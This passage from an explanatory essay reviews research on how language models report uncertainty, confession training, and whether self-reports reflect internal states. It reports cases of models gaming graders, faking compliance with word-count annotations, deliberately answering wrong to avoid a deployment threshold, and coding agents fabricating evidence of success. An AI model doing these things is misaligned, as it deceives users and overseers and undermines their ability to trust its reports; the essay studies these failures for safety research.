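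The experiments don't show that the trained model detects its uncertainty, either. The model might instead have learned which kinds of factual question tend to produce conflicting answers. The other two sets of questions don't rule this out, since those questions also have short factual answers.

### Rewarding a separate confession

A hedge is part of the answer, so training that rewards confident answers can discourage it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate reports of uncertainty from the answer, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a confession. In this report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

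During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and receives more for admitting it.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look correct. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

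Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it learned to fool, so its answers got worse while their scores improved. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate and eventually included nearly all of its failures.

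*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task and then confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick gets more reward on average. If denying the trick would fool the grader half of the time, an honest confession gets more reward than a denial as long as the grader accepts it more than half of the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

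### Why confessions may miss factual errors

This incentive works only if the model can detect what it did wrong. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake.

This fits the view of Yona and colleagues that confession training did not carry over to hallucinations because the model has no internal sign of such errors. OpenAI sounds more positive. It says the model was very likely to confess to the behaviours its tests were designed to provoke, which include hallucinations. But that statement combines several kinds of misbehaviour, so the confession rate for hallucinations could be much lower.

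The follow-up by Barak and colleagues, published in January 2026, compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The model's confessions were mostly accurate even before training when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had therefore failed an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure.

Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. In that test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly state the aim of staying below the limit. It is much easier for a grader to check whether an answer is wrong than to determine why the model gave it, so this kind of training may improve reports about actions more than reports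 about motives.

A model can also confess accurately without introspection, by rereading its answer and finding the fault there. Barak and colleagues noted that the model also has access to its earlier internal activations. They suggested testing whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, but had not yet done so. If it did equally well on both, the confessions would be useful but would give no evidence of self-monitoring.

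### Accurate reports without training on reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model's self-reports can become accurate even when training never rewards them. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had weights for five features, such as noise and price, but the training data contained only the choices.

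In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, from −100 to 100. They compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. The hidden weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them by common sense, and it couldn't see its earlier choices.

Early in training, the model's choices already matched the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, the correlation between choices and weights had risen to 0.92, and the correlation between reports and choices to 0.83. Stopping training once the choices were good would have left a model that described itself poorly.

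The timing may depend on where the network stores what it has learned. The researchers switched off parts of the training layer by layer and found that the later version relied on layers that were 5 or 6 steps closer to the input. They suspect that a preference has to appear early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. A smaller, 40-layer model did not learn to report accurately, but its reports were much better when the researchers confined the training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

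Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal sign that a report comes from the same process as the choice. They measured how much each part of the trained add-on contributed to the choices (*d*) and to the reports (*r*), and compared the two lists of numbers:

similarity = (*d* · *r*) / (|*d*| × |*r*|)

A similarity of 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated. The researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned the same character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. In a further test, the researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate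 ones to recover the same share of the effect.

This is evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, meaning that they depended on what drove the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model, and a low score is especially weak evidence. The result also depended on the model. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with reports that tended to contradict their choices. The experiment also didn't involve hedges. To hedge accurately, a model has to detect its doubt about each new answer, whereas a preference stays the same across conversations.

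### More candour without more monitoring

Developers can make an assistant sound candid much more easily than they can make its candour accurate. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that instructing models to express uncertainty made them sound slightly less decisive on average. But the models hedged answers they were confident in and gave uncertain ones decisively, so the extra hedges were of little use.

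When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples of self-correction, it interrupted itself more often but did not correct itself more successfully. Adding the word "wait" can prompt a real check, so extra cues are not always empty, but the number of cues can't be used to measure how many checks succeeded.

There is less direct evidence about training that rewards candid-sounding replies, and the concern rests mostly on an argument about incentives. If raters prefer answers that include "I double-checked this" but can't see whether the model checked anything, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write the sentence without checking. Yona and colleagues see a similar risk that models will learn to hedge based on surface signs. Confession training reduces the risk by rewarding accurate reports, but only to the extent that the grader can judge their accuracy.

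Training may also teach models to deny things about themselves. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models what creative writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment, had them respond to it, and then asked them to describe the experience. The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the 4,595 conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0%. For some models, the rate of denial depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.1 gave a denial in 5% of replies when asked to choose a prompt and 85% when asked to describe the experience.

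DeTure argues that a model trained to misdescribe itself in this way cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else. The benchmark doesn't test this. It counts denials without establishing that they are false, and it doesn't measure whether models that deny more also hedge less accurately. Macar and colleagues provide better evidence that training can suppress accurate self-reports. When they weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, it reported more injected concepts.

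### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that said "I double-checked this" without checking anything would therefore breach the spec, even if its answer was right.

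KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a section on human oversight to its Model Spec, asking models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, so style should now depend more on what users prefer. That could create a conflict when a user likes confident answers, because the model must still be truthful about its uncertainty.

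These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Requiring a model to be truthful about its uncertainty also can't give it an accurate signal of that uncertainty if it lacks one.

### Showing the check or the change

Some problems with verbal cues may be easier to solve by replacing the cue. An assistant can show users something they can verify, or act on its uncertainty itself. The exchange about Lisbon and Denver offers several opportunities:

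| What the assistant wants to convey | Verbal cue | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about one fact | "I may be wrong about this." | Mark the time difference as uncertain, or look it up |
| A completed check | "I've double-checked." | "4 p.m. in Lisbon − 7 hours = 9 a.m. in Denver" |
| A correction | "I apologise for the confusion." | "Changed 11 a.m. to 9 a.m." |
| Better behaviour in future | "I'll double-check from now on." | A saved instruction that the user can read and delete |

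Yona and colleagues recommend marking the specific date or line of code in doubt, so the user can check it without distrusting the whole answer. They also want hedges to give the reason for the doubt. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" can clarify the request, while one who reads "I don't recall" has reason to look elsewhere. To choose between these hedges, the model would have to identify the source of its uncertainty, which is harder than detecting that it is uncertain.

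An assistant with a search tool could look up facts it is uncertain about, which would spare the user the work of checking them. But it would still need a good signal of uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that current search agents lack such a signal and search too often. Unnecessary searches waste time, but they do less harm than a confident wrong answer.

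Other experiments support giving users something to check. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, precise descriptions of the chosen pieces helped people reject wrong placements, even though the descriptions expressed no doubt. A confession-style list could work similarly for requests with several requirements. If an assistant recommending a smart lock had to write "delivery within a week: no, two weeks" next to the deadline, the user would be less likely to miss the error. This use of confessions still needs testing with users.

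A change in the software can prevent repeated mistakes more effectively than a promise can. In Gumaan's experiment, blocking a failed command prevented more exact repeats than an instruction did, but it did not help the agent solve more tasks.

A displayed check can also be false. The coding agents studied by Zhao, Li and colleagues sometimes fabricated evidence of success. The software should therefore produce the record from what happened, such as the search it ran or the test that passed, not from the model's description. Even a genuine record may lead users to check less, as the diagram of reasoning steps did in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. Showing exactly what the check covered would help, so that a user who sees the time conversion doesn't assume the assistant also checked whether the colleague is free.
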